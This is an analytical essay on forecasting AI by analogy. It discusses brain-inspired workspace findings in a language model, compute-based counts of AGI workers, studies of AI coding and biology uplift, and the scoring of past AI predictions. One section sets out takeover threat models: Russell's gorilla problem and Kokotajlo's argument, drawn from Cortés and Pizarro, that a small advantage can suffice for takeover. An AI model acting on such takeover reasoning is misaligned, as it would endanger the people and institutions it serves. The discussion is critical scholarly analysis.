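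$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the numbers at layer $\ell$, and $h_{\text{final}}$ for those at the last layer, at the same point in the text or later. The average covers a thousand different prompts, so it captures what a given pattern disposes the model to output across contexts. The result was one pattern of activity for each word the model might output.

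The researchers chose these patterns only because the model could put them into words, but the patterns also had other properties of a workspace. When the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and named the franc as the old currency. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Removing the strongest patterns left the model's fluency mostly intact but damaged its ability to reason in several steps.

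Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain, commented on the study at Anthropic's invitation. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they call it a landmark but list differences between the brain's workspace and the model's. The brain's workspace depends on loops of activity that sustain themselves, while a transformer passes information in one direction for each token it produces. The model's workspace seems to hold about six ideas at once, more than the three or four usually estimated for people. It is also unclear whether ideas enter it as suddenly as they enter human awareness. Both men have a stake in the theory, though Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings in another company's model.

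Brains and language models may have arrived at the same solution because it is useful for flexible reasoning, as Dehaene and Naccache suggest. But the two research traditions are partly connected. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* traces global workspace theory to early AI, where Oliver Selfridge imagined the parts of a program as shouting demons and Allen Newell pictured them as experts around a blackboard. Psychologists took up these ideas, and Bernard Baars turned them into a theory of consciousness in the 1980s.

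The theory suggested a hypothesis about models that already existed, and experiments on those models supported it. But the theory would have been a poor basis for a forecast. Transformers lack the loops that sustain the brain's workspace, so someone who compared the two designs part by part would probably have concluded that transformers had no workspace. Training produced something like one, though nobody had aimed for it. This weakens Karpathy's kind of argument, because a model may perform a function even if its design has no obvious part for it.

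Dehaene and Naccache point out that AI systems still lack a lasting memory of events. Researchers could test how much this limits AI at work by giving a system the same job for several months and seeing whether it improves as a new employee would.

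## Can facts about brains or individual abilities answer questions about society?

Even if AI systems learned on the job as well as a new employee does, we wouldn't know how many of them companies could run, or how much they would change research and the economy. Forecasters often estimate the number of AI workers by dividing the available computation by the amount they think one worker needs. From that number they infer how much research the workers would do and how fast the economy would grow.

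### From brain computation to economic growth

The 2024 essay *Counting AGIs* asks how many copies of an AGI its developers could run when they first build one. Its basic formula is

$$N = \frac{C}{c}$$

where $C$ is the computation available per second and $c$ is what one AGI uses. If AGI arrives in 2030, the whole chain looks like this:

1. **Computation.** The largest training run that the essay considers possible before 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If it takes 100 days, the chips perform about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP/s. This step assumes that the developer then uses the same chips, and no others, to run the system.
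2. **Workers.** Dividing by Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain gives 23 million AGIs. This assumes that each one needs as much computation as a brain and can do whatever a human professional can.
3. **Research.** The essay puts the number of human machine-learning researchers somewhere between a thousand and tens of thousands, so the AGIs would far outnumber them. This assumes that more workers bring proportionally more research.
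4. **Growth.** The United States has about 135 million full-time workers, so 100 million AGIs of average productivity would come close to doubling its workforce. This assumes that AGIs can replace people in every task that limits output.

The essay calculates the first two steps and treats the others loosely, but even the calculated results vary enormously. We can count the tokens an AGI would produce instead of using the brain, assuming that a person gets through ten words a second. If each token takes as much computation as it did for GPT-4, the developer could run about 6 billion AGIs in 2030. If the computation per token rises in proportion to training computation, it could run only about 8,000. The essay considers the second assumption harder to justify, but without it the estimates still range from 20 million to 6 billion.

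These figures also assume that a token from the AGI is worth as much as a token of human thought. If the AGI needs a thousand tokens for every one that a person would need, 23 million workers become 23,000. (The essay's printed formula has this adjustment upside down, but its results apply it correctly.)

Readers disputed the first two steps. One argued that a company whose AGIs could do any remote job would outbid everyone else for chips, so most of the world's computers would soon run AGIs. Another answered that customers need time to decide what to buy and cloud providers have contracts to honour. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what an AGI needs, which would make 23 million a minimum. But another reader expected the first AGI to use wasteful methods that need far more computation than a brain, which would make the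 number much smaller at first.

We can check the second step against a company that already exists. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that the chips OpenAI uses to run its models perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, enough for roughly 100,000 brains. It also estimates that GPT-5 produces about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at a normal speed gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, while GPT-5 needs between 800,000 and 8 million to do a day's worth of METR's software tasks. Combining these two rates gives about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. So two reasonable methods give answers about 70 times apart for the same chips. (Epoch AI puts the gap at 500 times, which doesn't fit its own figures.)

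Epoch AI's count of digital workers covers only tasks that AI can already do. The leading AI companies employ about 10,000 people. If each digital worker could replace a researcher, OpenAI could multiply that number by 70 by assigning a tenth of its digital workers to research. It can't, because extra copies don't help with a task that no copy can do.

Adding researchers also means more duplicated work and more competition for chips to run experiments. If, for illustration, research speed rises with the square root of the number of researchers, a workforce a thousand times larger would speed up research only about 32 times. The last step, to explosive growth, is just as uncertain. Epoch AI explains that the case for such growth depends on AI *fully* substituting for workers, since companies can double their chips in a year but nobody can double the human population. Without full substitution,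 the tasks that still need people would hold growth back.

### How evidence weakens along a chain

A *correlation* measures how closely two quantities vary together, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 (or −1, if one falls as the other rises) for a perfect one. Suppose, for illustration, that computation has a correlation of 0.8 with the number of AI workers, that the number of workers has one of 0.6 with research output, and that research output has one of 0.5 with growth. If the relations are linear and each quantity depends only on the one before it, apart from unrelated influences, the correlations multiply:

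$$0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.24$$

Squaring the correlation between two quantities gives the share of the variance in one that the other accounts for. Since 0.24² is about 0.06, computation accounts for only about 6% of the variance in growth, although the correlation at each step looks respectable. Research output accounts for 25%, and a forecaster who could measure it directly would not improve her forecast by also measuring computation. Statisticians say that research output *screens off* computation.

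The multiplication rule fails if the first quantity also affects the last by another route. For example, building data centres adds to economic output regardless of what the AI inside them can do, so computation could predict growth better than the chain implies.

It also fails when a lower-level fact sets a hard limit. If the world's chips could run only 10,000 AGIs at human speed, we could be confident that AGIs would not replace 100 million office workers, however little we knew about the steps in between. But having enough chips for 100 million AGIs would not show that anyone will build them or that employers will want them.

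Correlations can even change sign between levels. Using the 1930 US census, the sociologist W. S. Robinson showed in 1950 that people born abroad were slightly more likely than others to be illiterate, with a correlation of 0.12. But states with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53, because immigrants tended to settle in states where more of the other residents could read. A true finding about individuals therefore may not hold when we compare whole populations. For example, programmers who use AI may write far more code than before without their industry producing much more software.

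### Where researchers have measured the loss

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested almost exactly this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and used Microsoft's records to find out when many of them started using AI tools. They compared each one with a developer who had been about as active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

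| What the developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes offered for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and deciding what to ship. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI output and human effort is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all, and 0.25 means that they are poor substitutes.

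Their model shows how such a bottleneck limits the gain. Suppose AI makes the output of one stage unlimited while people put the same effort into the next stage. If $\sigma$ is the elasticity and $\theta$ is the percentage rise in the next stage's output when its input from the earlier stage rises by 1%, the next stage's output grows at most by a factor of

$$(1-\theta)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

With $\sigma$ at 0.25 and $\theta$ at an illustrative 0.5, this comes to about 1.26, so even an infinite supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only about 26%. The ceiling disappears if AI takes over the later stages too, so it limits coding tools but not an AGI.

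The developers chose when to adopt AI, and people may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on their earlier activity and running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They could not measure software quality directly, and they did not cover programs that companies write for their own use. They found that the number of new apps rose in three of four large marketplaces and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four.

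A laboratory trial measured a different loss, between the information a model can provide and what a person can do with it. AI models do well on written biology tests, and many people worry that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Both groups could search the internet, but only one could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with their safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus.

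Of the 77 novices with AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Subject experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction) had expected 27% with models and 12% without. They overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much the models would help.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%) and was ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The result is consistent with a modest benefit or none, but not with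 the large benefit people had feared because of the models' test scores.

The participants' accounts suggest why the expected benefit didn't appear. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The models often recommended wrong DNA sequences, and a novice may not notice such a mistake. Newer models may make fewer of these errors, and people may get better at using them. The trial also made some things easier than they would be outside a study, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. The trial is good evidence about novices in 2025, but we can't use it to set a limit on what later models will let people do.

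### Gorillas, conquerors and growth

Some analogies start with groups, which avoids most of the steps from brains to society. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes what he calls the *gorilla problem*. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the human line. Humans became more intelligent, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide to do. Russell asks whether people could keep control of their own future if they built machines much more intelligent than themselves.

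The gorilla comparison supports the claim that one species can end up at the mercy of another without any hostility. People have harmed gorillas mostly by clearing forests and hunting for meat. Even the recovery of mountain gorillas, to just over 1,000, happened because people chose to protect them.

The main difference between the two cases is that gorillas did not design humans, whereas AI developers choose how to train their systems, can test them before release and can decide not to build them. Russell replies that design helps only if developers know how to give a machine the right objective, and his book argues that the usual way of giving machines objectives is unsafe.

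Another weakness of the comparison between humans and gorillas is that humans had brains of about the modern size for hundreds of thousands of years before they seriously threatened gorillas. The threat came from large populations with guns and chainsaws, so greater individual intelligence was not enough by itself. AI systems might become a threat much faster, because developers can copy them and they start with human knowledge, but this argument relies on facts about software rather than the history of gorillas.

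Other forecasters look to conflicts between human societies. Kokotajlo (2020) wrote *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* in response to people who thought nobody could take over the world without more power than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each overthrew an American empire with a few hundred Spaniards and their local allies. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo thought fairly small advantages in technology and strategy probably explained these victories, and inferred that an AI might not need an overwhelming lead either.

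Historians give several other causes. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists the conquerors' boldness, guns and horses, along with divisions within the empires. Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in an ambush while an army of some 40,000 was nearby, then allied himself with local peoples before marching on the Inca city of Cuzco. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* adds that smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital in 1521, the year Cortés took it.

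Disease is the most important disanalogy, because smallpox did much of the damage without any plan or skill by the Spanish. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. A critic answered that Afonso had taken trading ports rather than civilisations, a much more ordinary achievement. An AI would also depend on people for its chips and electricity, but Cortés likewise depended on local enemies of the Aztecs for most of his soldiers.

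These cases refute the claim that a small group can never defeat a much larger one, but they don't show how often this happens. Barnett's objection to hand-picked examples applies here, because expeditions that failed are less famous. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived. Kokotajlo said that he was not a historian and that his cases did not prove anything about AI.

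Since 2000, the economist Robin Hanson has used the whole history of economic growth as a source for analogy. He divides it into *growth modes*, periods in which the world economy grew fairly steadily. By his rough figures, the economy doubled about every quarter of a million years while people lived by hunting, about every 900 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth sped up nearly 300-fold at the first change and 60-fold at the second. If a third change were of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

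This argument compares economies with economies, so it needs no conversion from brains. It gives good reason to doubt that growth will always stay at about 3% a year. It is a much weaker guide to how fast growth could become, because it rests on only two past changes of growth mode, and the size of the economy 10,000 years ago is largely guesswork. The main difference is that people did most of the work in all three modes, so growth has never depended on a workforce that factories can make. Hanson replies that this difference favours faster growth, because if machines can do all human work, the workforce can grow as quickly as factories can produce machines.

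His reply is plausible, but like the last step of the chain, it assumes full substitution. If even a few essential tasks still need people, those tasks could hold back an economy the way human review held back software releases. The history of growth cannot show whether any such tasks will remain.

### Adoption and employment in 2026

Records of what firms and workers are doing bear on these questions more directly. By February 2026, an estimated 22% to 29% of some 128,000 projects on GitHub had adopted coding agents. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that pace, half of all firms would be using AI around early 2031. New technologies often spread faster midway through their adoption than at the start,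 so this could happen sooner. But a firm may count as a user even if it has given AI only one small task, so the share is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that AI had not displaced workers widely, but that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. AI is one likely cause, because beginners often do the simpler tasks that it handles best. Other causes could also contribute, such as technology companies cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

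A forecast, based on AI's exam results, that most office workers would be unemployed by now would have been wrong. But these figures describe the systems that firms could buy in 2026, most of which still need people to check their work. More capable systems might spread differently. For example, an entrepreneur could start a company with AI workers and take customers from older firms that had never adopted AI. The share of existing firms that use AI would then understate how fast AI was changing the economy.

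## How accurate have forecasts by analogy been when scored?

Nobody can yet score AI forecasts based on the fate of gorillas or the history of economic growth, because the events they predict have not happened. In other fields, researchers have compared forecasts by analogy with outcomes. Most of these tests used analogies between similar cases, such as two pay disputes, so they show how well analogies work under good conditions. Medicine has a long record of inferences from one kind of system to another, because researchers usually test new treatments on animals before people.

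### Eight disguised conflicts

People who reason by analogy often stop at the first case that fits. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, its staff relied only on Milford Haven, a British oil port they considered the most similar site. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell this case and test whether a stricter procedure gives better forecasts. The journal version, Green and Armstrong (2007), has the same main results.

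The researchers described eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised conflicts that experts might recognise, and listed three to six possible outcomes for each. Some experts simply chose the outcome they expected. Others followed a procedure called *structured analogies*:

1. The expert lists as many similar cases as she can, with the similarities and differences.
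2. She rates each case's similarity to the conflict from 0 to 10.
3. She marks which of the possible outcomes each case's own outcome most resembles.
4. The researchers take the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast.

One expert rated how similar the takeover bid between two telecommunications companies was to three other cases: a bank takeover (8 out of 10), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The forecast was therefore based on the bank takeover, which had the highest rating.

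The table gives the share of correct forecasts, averaged so that each conflict counts equally.

| Forecasts | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 28% |
| Experts without the procedure | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all | 97 | 46% |
| Expert listed one case | 53 | 38% |
| Expert listed two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

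Structured analogies were more accurate than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts. In the dam dispute, 92% of forecasts from analogies were correct, against 50% from unaided experts. Analogies did worse only in the nurses' dispute (57% against 73%), though in the takeover just one in twelve forecasts from analogies was correct. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large in favour of analogies would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

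The 60% figure is less secure. It rests on 23 forecasts, about three per conflict, so chance alone could have moved it by some 20 percentage points either way. The researchers also did not assign experts to the methods at random, and they could not have randomized who was able to recall two similar cases. Experts who could recall two may have understood the conflicts better to begin with. But general experience does not explain the result, since experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest. Experts who knew their chosen cases firsthand did better than those who had only read or heard about them.

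The fixed rule in step 4 helped too. After listing their cases, the experts made their own forecasts, and 42% of these were right. In the 22 forecasts where they went against their own analogies, they were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a companion study in which unaided experts were right in 28% of the forecasts they felt sure of and 41% of those they felt unsure of.

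Structured analogies cut experts' error rate by about a fifth, from 68% to 54%. Green reported in an earlier study that role-playing a conflict cut errors by 47%, so analogies may not have been the best method available.

### One close case or many

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team that was designing a school course in decision-making. The members individually estimated that preparing a proposal for Israel's education ministry would take between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked a colleague who knew the field how similar teams had done. The colleague recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

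Kahneman called the team's first estimates an *inside view* because they came from the details of the project. He called the record of similar teams an *outside view*. The colleague had known that record but had not used it until somebody asked.

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, in *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (2012), tested this idea on private-equity investors, who buy companies to sell them at a profit. A reference class of past investments gave better results than a few cases the investor already knew well. We would expect this if people remember striking successes more easily than ordinary deals.

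The researchers' other test concerned film revenues. McKinsey Quarterly notes that film executives often build a detailed case for what a film will earn and look at comparable films only afterwards, if at all. Lovallo and colleagues proposed *similarity-based forecasting*, which gives more weight to the cases most like the target. In its simplest form, such a forecast is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i s_i\, y_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

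where $y_i$ is what film $i$ earned and $s_i$ is its similarity to the new film. Suppose three earlier films earned $20 million, $50 million and $200 million, and have similarities of 6, 3 and 1. The forecast is (120 + 150 + 200) / 10, or $47 million. The closest film alone would give $20 million, and a plain average would give $90 million.

Using more cases did not help in the study of conflicts. Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all 210 analogies that their experts had rated, and each gave 39% or 40% correct forecasts, compared with 46% for the closest case. Two differences between the studies could explain this. A list of past investments can include deals that nobody would think of unprompted, whereas the conflict experts supplied only the cases they remembered. Averaging also suits a quantity such as revenue better than a choice between a strike and a settlement.

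Forecasting tournaments provide evidence from many more questions. Between 2011 and 2015, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events for a programme run by US intelligence. The researchers gave some volunteers less than an hour of training, which included a lesson on starting from a *comparison class*, or reference class. For a question about whether a ruler will lose power, this could be the record of similar rulers.

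The project measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which in its simplest form is the average of

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported in 2016 that the training improved scores by 6% to 11% over four years. But it also taught other skills, such as updating on news and reviewing past mistakes, and the researchers could not say how much of the gain came from comparison classes.

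All these analogies stay at one level of analysis. The forecaster compares a conflict with other conflicts, or a film with other films, and the outcomes of the past cases are known and in the same units as the forecast. Even then, analogies do not always help. Green and Armstrong cite a 1993 study of sales promotions in which forecasts based on similar past promotions were no more accurate than an experienced buyer's.

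### From animals to people

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 122 reviews covering 367 therapies for 54 diseases and conditions. Of the 281 therapies first tested in animals more than ten years earlier, half had reached a study in people, 40% had reached a randomised controlled trial (which assigns patients to treatments by chance), and 5% had been approved.

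Approval rates varied widely between diseases. Regulators approved 20% of the 15 cancer therapies but only 1% of the 166 therapies for the heart and circulation, a group that included stroke. That group made up more than half the sample, and about one in ten of the remaining therapies was approved.

The same review reports 86% "concordance" between animal and human results, a figure that is easy to misread and hard to reconcile with an approval rate of 5%. Among the 62 therapies with at least five animal studies, 79% of animal studies and 62% of clinical studies had positive results. For each therapy, Ineichen and colleagues divided the clinical share by the animal share. The combined ratio was 0.86, meaning that a clinical study was typically 86% as likely to be positive as an animal study of the same therapy.

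This ratio does not measure how often animal and human results agree. Suppose that one therapy succeeds in 80% of animal studies and 40% of human ones, and another succeeds in 40% of animal studies and 80% of human ones. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average to 1 on the logarithmic scale that such analyses use. That would count as perfect concordance, although anyone who relied on the animal studies would have picked the worse therapy. *Animal to human translation*, a 2019 review, describes a study that compared results case by case and found that animal and human results agreed for three of six treatments.

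Several other differences separate the approval rate from the concordance figure:

- The approval rate counts a therapy that nobody tried in people as unapproved, just like one that failed. Of all 367 therapies, 165 reached a study in people and 14 won approval, which is about 8% of those tested.
- A positive study is a much lower bar than approval. Many early trials are small and have no comparison group, and Ineichen and colleagues relied on each study's own conclusion about whether the therapy had worked. In randomised trials, the share of positive results fell to 50%.
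- Approval also depends on funding, manufacturing and expected profits, as Sueur (2026), in *The 5% Problem*, acknowledges, although he wants medicine to rely less on animals.
- A drug can succeed at something else. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) followed up rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries. Of 83 drugs with enough clinical data to classify, 3 won full approval as new drugs for the use that researchers had tested, while 29 had approval for a different one.

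Ineichen and colleagues suspect that the main problem is weak design in both animal studies and early trials. Researchers often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, although most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.4. Someone could have noticed these differences in advance.

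Sueur replies that careful animal studies find smaller effects than careless ones, so better design would not fix the method. But if careless studies exaggerate, we should expect careful ones to find smaller effects, and those would be closer to the disappointing results in people. To settle this, researchers would have to compare how well careful and careless studies predict the same human trials.

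Neither the approval rate nor the concordance figure tells a forecaster how far to change her mind. For that she needs the likelihood ratio, and drug safety provides one. *Six decades of evidence* (2026) cites an industry analysis in which animal tests flagged 48% of the problems that later appeared in people, and correctly gave the all-clear in 84% of the cases where none appeared. The likelihood ratio for a warning is therefore

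$$\frac{0.48}{1 - 0.84} = 3$$

The analysis also found that 43% of the warnings were followed by a problem in people, which implies that about 20% of all cases had a problem. So a warning raised the probability of a problem from about 20% to 43%, and an all-clear lowered it to about 14%. These figures come only from drugs that went on to human trials. Developers dropped others after animal tests, and nobody knows how those would have affected people.

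Laboratory animals and people share organs and much of their biochemistry, yet a warning from animal tests only tripled the odds of harm in people. Anyone who treats a comparison between brains and AI systems as much stronger evidence should be able to explain why.

For 49 of the therapies in the review, the first published animal study came after the first clinical trial, so those animal results were not forecasts.

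### Past predictions about AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. The predicted years often differed by half a century. Just over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

Armstrong and Sotala's data did not support the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

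By 2012, the dates of 15 predictions had passed without human-level AI. Those dates had been set about as far ahead as the others, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a bad sign for the predictions still open. The similarity does suggest that forecasters say "about twenty years" more from habit than from calculation. But because human-level AI did not exist in 2012, every prediction with a known result had to be a failure, and those with later dates could not yet be scored.

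The paper's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. It came from a spreadsheet error, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had read as "expert or not" recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority instead of, say, a model. Moravec and Kurzweil were among the people who appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

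| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The samples are small, but the groups seem to differ. People who chose to work on general AI expected it soonest, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose such work. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. A survey from the early 1970s is consistent with this. Most of the computer scientists in it did not expect human-level AI by 2014, yet the database seems to have counted the whole survey as one prediction. AI Impacts concludes that predictions about AI are less reliable than many other kinds, but probably still fairly informative.

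Armstrong and Sotala did not separately score predictions of when AI would arrive that were based on comparing computers with the brain. They noted that forecasters who made such predictions often failed to show that building AI would require no new insights.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines a few cases in detail. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language. They were leading experts, and computers were already doing mathematics that had previously required highly skilled people. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the organisers judged how hard a task would be for a machine by how hard it was for people, so language looked easy.

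In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, compared AI research to alchemy. He noticed that early successes in AI kept leading to grand claims and then to unexpected trouble, and he correctly predicted that the current optimism would fade. His prediction relied on an analogy within one level, between earlier AI projects and current ones. He went too far when he suggested that digital computers were close to their limits.

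Armstrong and colleagues also divided the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and had nine volunteers score them, allowing until 2011 for them to come true. Of the volunteers' 531 judgements, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. An assessment that Kurzweil commissioned had found 127 of 147 predictions correct. When Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the book's predictions for 2019, the assessors judged more than half to be plainly false.

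Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% impressive because many of the statements were specific. But most of the statements extended trends in computing and guessed how people would use the resulting technology, so their accuracy is weak evidence about whether brains are a good guide to AI.

### Why the record is so thin

So far, events have tested only the hardware and growth-rate parts of Moravec's and Cotra's forecasts, and the most important dates have not been resolved. Many forecasts of human-level AI will also succeed or fail together. If a hundred people use an analogy with the brain to predict human-level AI by 2040, we will learn little more about their method from the outcome than we would from a single forecast.

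Well-known forecasts are also a biased sample. People still retell the 1903 newspaper forecast because it failed so quickly, but few would remember a cautious analogy that turned out to be roughly right.

Other claims are too vague to score. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer could behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing. Armstrong and colleagues derived the testable prediction that a project using brain-like components would be more likely to produce human-like behaviour than one using standard programming. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge. Language models now hold fluent conversations, but they are networks loosely inspired by the brain that run on ordinary chips. Searle's supporters and critics could each cite them as evidence, because nobody had specified what "brain-like" meant.

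### What a fair test would record

A fair test of analogies across levels would start before anyone knew the outcomes. For each question, the forecaster would write down:

1. the exact event, the deadline and who will judge the result;
2. the source of the analogy, how she chose it and which other sources she considered;
3. the link she assumes, and any disanalogy that could break it;
4. her probability before she considers the analogy, and her probability afterwards.

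In the study of conflicts, different people used the two methods. The last item avoids this weakness by having the same person give both probabilities, so the difference between their Brier scores shows whether the analogy helped. The organisers would have to publish every forecast, including the dull ones.

A study comparing two separate groups needs about 190 independent forecasts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 32% and 46% correct. Questions about the arrival of human-level AI cannot supply that many, but questions about particular tasks over the next year or two could.

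Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a household robot will be able to clear a table in nine out of ten unfamiliar kitchens by the end of 2027. She then considers Moravec's argument that evolutionarily old skills are hard to automate, and lowers her estimate to 20%. Her Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.04 if no robot manages it, and worsens from 0.36 to 0.64 if one does.

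## When should evidence from the AI systems themselves come first?

How useful an analogy is depends on what direct measurements have already settled. A forecaster who wonders when household robots will clear tables could test today's robots in ten unfamiliar kitchens. If they clear the tables in nine, Moravec's argument about old skills adds little to what she knows about whether robots can do the task. If they clear none, she has learned what robots can't do today, but very little about what they will do by the end of 2027.

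### When a measurement makes an analogy redundant

Let $H$ be a claim about an AI system, $D$ a direct measurement of that system and $A$ an analogy. The measurement screens off the analogy, as research output screened off computation in the chain from chips to economic growth, when

$$P(H \mid D, A) = P(H \mid D)$$

The analogy then leaves the probability unchanged. Suppose a model has translated many thousands of business letters, 90% of them correctly, and $H$ is the claim that it will translate the next similar letter correctly. The probability of $H$ is 90%, whether or not the model's network resembles the language areas of the brain. The resemblance may help explain the model's success, but the 90% already includes any effect the resemblance has.

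With a short test, the screening is only approximate. Suppose two forecasters agree that a model gets either 90% or 50% of such letters right. One finds the comparison with the brain convincing and gives the higher rate an 80% chance, while the other gives it 20%. The model then gets 18 out of 20 letters right. That result is about 1,600 times as likely if the true rate is 90% as if it is 50%, so both forecasters end up more than 99% sure of the higher rate. Their disagreement about the brain separated their probabilities by 60 percentage points before the test, but by only about a quarter of a point afterward.

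A measurement has this effect only on the question it answers, and that question can be narrow. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Someone who knew only how well the agents monitor training runs would still need other evidence about how well they write that code.

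### Combining a direct forecast with an analogy

Nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet, so direct evidence about the future comes as a forecast with an error of its own. The standard way to combine two forecasts is to weight each by its *precision*, which is one divided by the square of its standard error (roughly, the typical size of its error). If $\sigma_d$ is the standard error of the direct forecast and $\sigma_a$ that of the analogy, the weight on the analogy is

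$$w_a = \frac{1/\sigma_a^2}{1/\sigma_a^2 + 1/\sigma_d^2}$$

If the direct forecast has a standard error of 3 years and the analogy has one of 12, the analogy gets 1/17 of the weight, or about 6%. If the direct forecast gives 2031 and the analogy gives 2048, the combined forecast is 2032. Including the analogy reduces the standard error only from 3 years to 2.9.

This calculation assumes that neither forecast is biased. Suppose the direct forecast has a bias of $b$ years, in a direction the forecaster does not know. Its average squared error rises from 9 to $9 + b^2$, so the analogy deserves more weight.

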